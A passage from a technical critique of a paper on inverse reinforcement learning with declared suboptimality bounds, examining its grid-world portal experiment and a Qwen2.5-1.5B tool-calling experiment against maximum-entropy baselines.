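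This saves computation but gives up the reward, since an advantage misleads an agent once the dynamics change, as in the rewired rooms.

The free version also fails to determine the scale of the advantages. If the baseline policy takes an action that no demonstrator takes, lowering that action's advantage reduces the loss without changing either penalty, so the loss has no minimum. Rewards between 0 and 1 would limit how low an advantage can go, but the network doesn't enforce that limit. In practice, a short training run keeps the advantage from falling further, so the learned scale depends on the length of the run.

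### The grid experiment

The tabular experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each carry an agent from an entrance to an exit. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the next knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other case, each demonstrator knew one portal that nobody else knew. Each demonstrator provided 100 recordings of 40 steps. The error is the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

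| Demonstrators | Constraints, 1 person | Constraints, 20 people | Maximum entropy, 1 person | Maximum entropy, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge increases | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With one person, the two cases are the same experiment, since that person knows one portal in both. The differences of 0.04 and 0.03 between the rows therefore show how much the results vary by chance. The advantage of the constraints at 20 people is many times larger, but the slight improvement of maximum entropy in the second row may be just noise.

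The result with one portal per demonstrator is impressive because no demonstrator is good, yet the method found a reward that makes their combined knowledge nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the coverage theorem. But the theorem concerns the worst reward in the set, while the experiment scores only the reward that the return gap selects, so the objective also explains part of the result.

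The error measure also tends to favor flatter rewards, and a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The return gap keeps the method from choosing a constant, but the table doesn't show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would do under the true one. Fu and colleagues, and most later work on adversarial IRL, test this.

The maximum-entropy baseline was also at a disadvantage. It used a temperature of 1 and had to choose rewards that sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, while the demonstrators followed fixed routes. In the two-room example, where each room's reward is between 0 and 1, a soft-optimal agent at that temperature heads for B at most 71% of the time, so the model can't represent even the noisy demonstrator's 90%. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would raise the reward until the model matched that rate. A lower temperature would have made the comparison fairer, but it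 would not have removed the effect of pooling.

Every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew all 20, had a declared bound of 0.1. The method thus did well without being told which demonstrators were better, which is encouraging for an observer who can only guess the bounds. But testing a single value doesn't show how the results depend on the guess. The bound may also be too tight for the recordings. As the paper defines it, the estimate omits everything after step 40, which carries 13% of the discounted weight. If all the reward lay in the goal, even a perfect demonstrator would appear to lose 0.13, which exceeds the bound.

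Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose bound and tightening it while monitoring validation performance and the penalties. In the two-room example, a growing penalty would show that a large gap conflicts with a small bound, but not which of the two is wrong.

### The language-model experiment

The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the single-network version of the loss. Each task was an arithmetic question whose solution takes one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others, but still gave the right numbers. The baseline wrote "unknown" everywhere.

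The researchers trained on 2,000 tasks and tested on 200. They measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above the same answer with one wrong tool name. Over ten runs, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five and averaged 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy. Training took nearly the same time with both methods.

Most of the lead was there with a single demonstrator, so that part can't come from intersecting several people's constraints. It more likely comes from the baseline policy, which writes "unknown" on every line. The return gap lowers the score of whatever the baseline does more often than the demonstrators, so by choosing this baseline, the observer has in effect told the method which mistake the demonstrators make.

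The failure of maximum entropy is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues attribute it to fitting pooled data from poor demonstrators. This explains why the model would favour "unknown", but "unknown" is never the alternative in the test. With all five demonstrators, the right tool appears in a fifth of the demonstrations of each line and a wrong one never does, so a well-fitted likelihood should be higher for the right tool. A score below the 0.5 of random guessing suggests that something else went wrong in the baseline.

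Neither experiment trained the reward and value networks of the full loss, since the grid experiment used the linear program and the language model experiment used an advantage head. Kim and colleagues also did not train a policy on the learned scores to test whether it used the tools correctly, whereas *rePIRL* did so with its frozen reward model. They did not compare their method with guided cost learning, adversarial IRL or IRLEED. They describe their neural version as a direct extension of the linear program and leave efficiency, the choice of optimiser and online learning to future work.

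The approach has one clear practical advantage over guided cost learning, since it learns the reward without a policy in the loop or further trials on a robot. Someone still has to train a policy on the learned reward, and that policy may reach states that the recordings did not cover, so the penalties were never applied there.

Later work has not yet filled these gaps. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a survey, still presents constraint-based IRL as a quadratic program with slack variables, for a finite environment with known transitions and features. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) handles mixed recordings from people of unknown skill and needs no declared bounds. It learns a score that stands in for a reward, but it aims for a robust policy and explicitly does not try to recover or transfer the reward.
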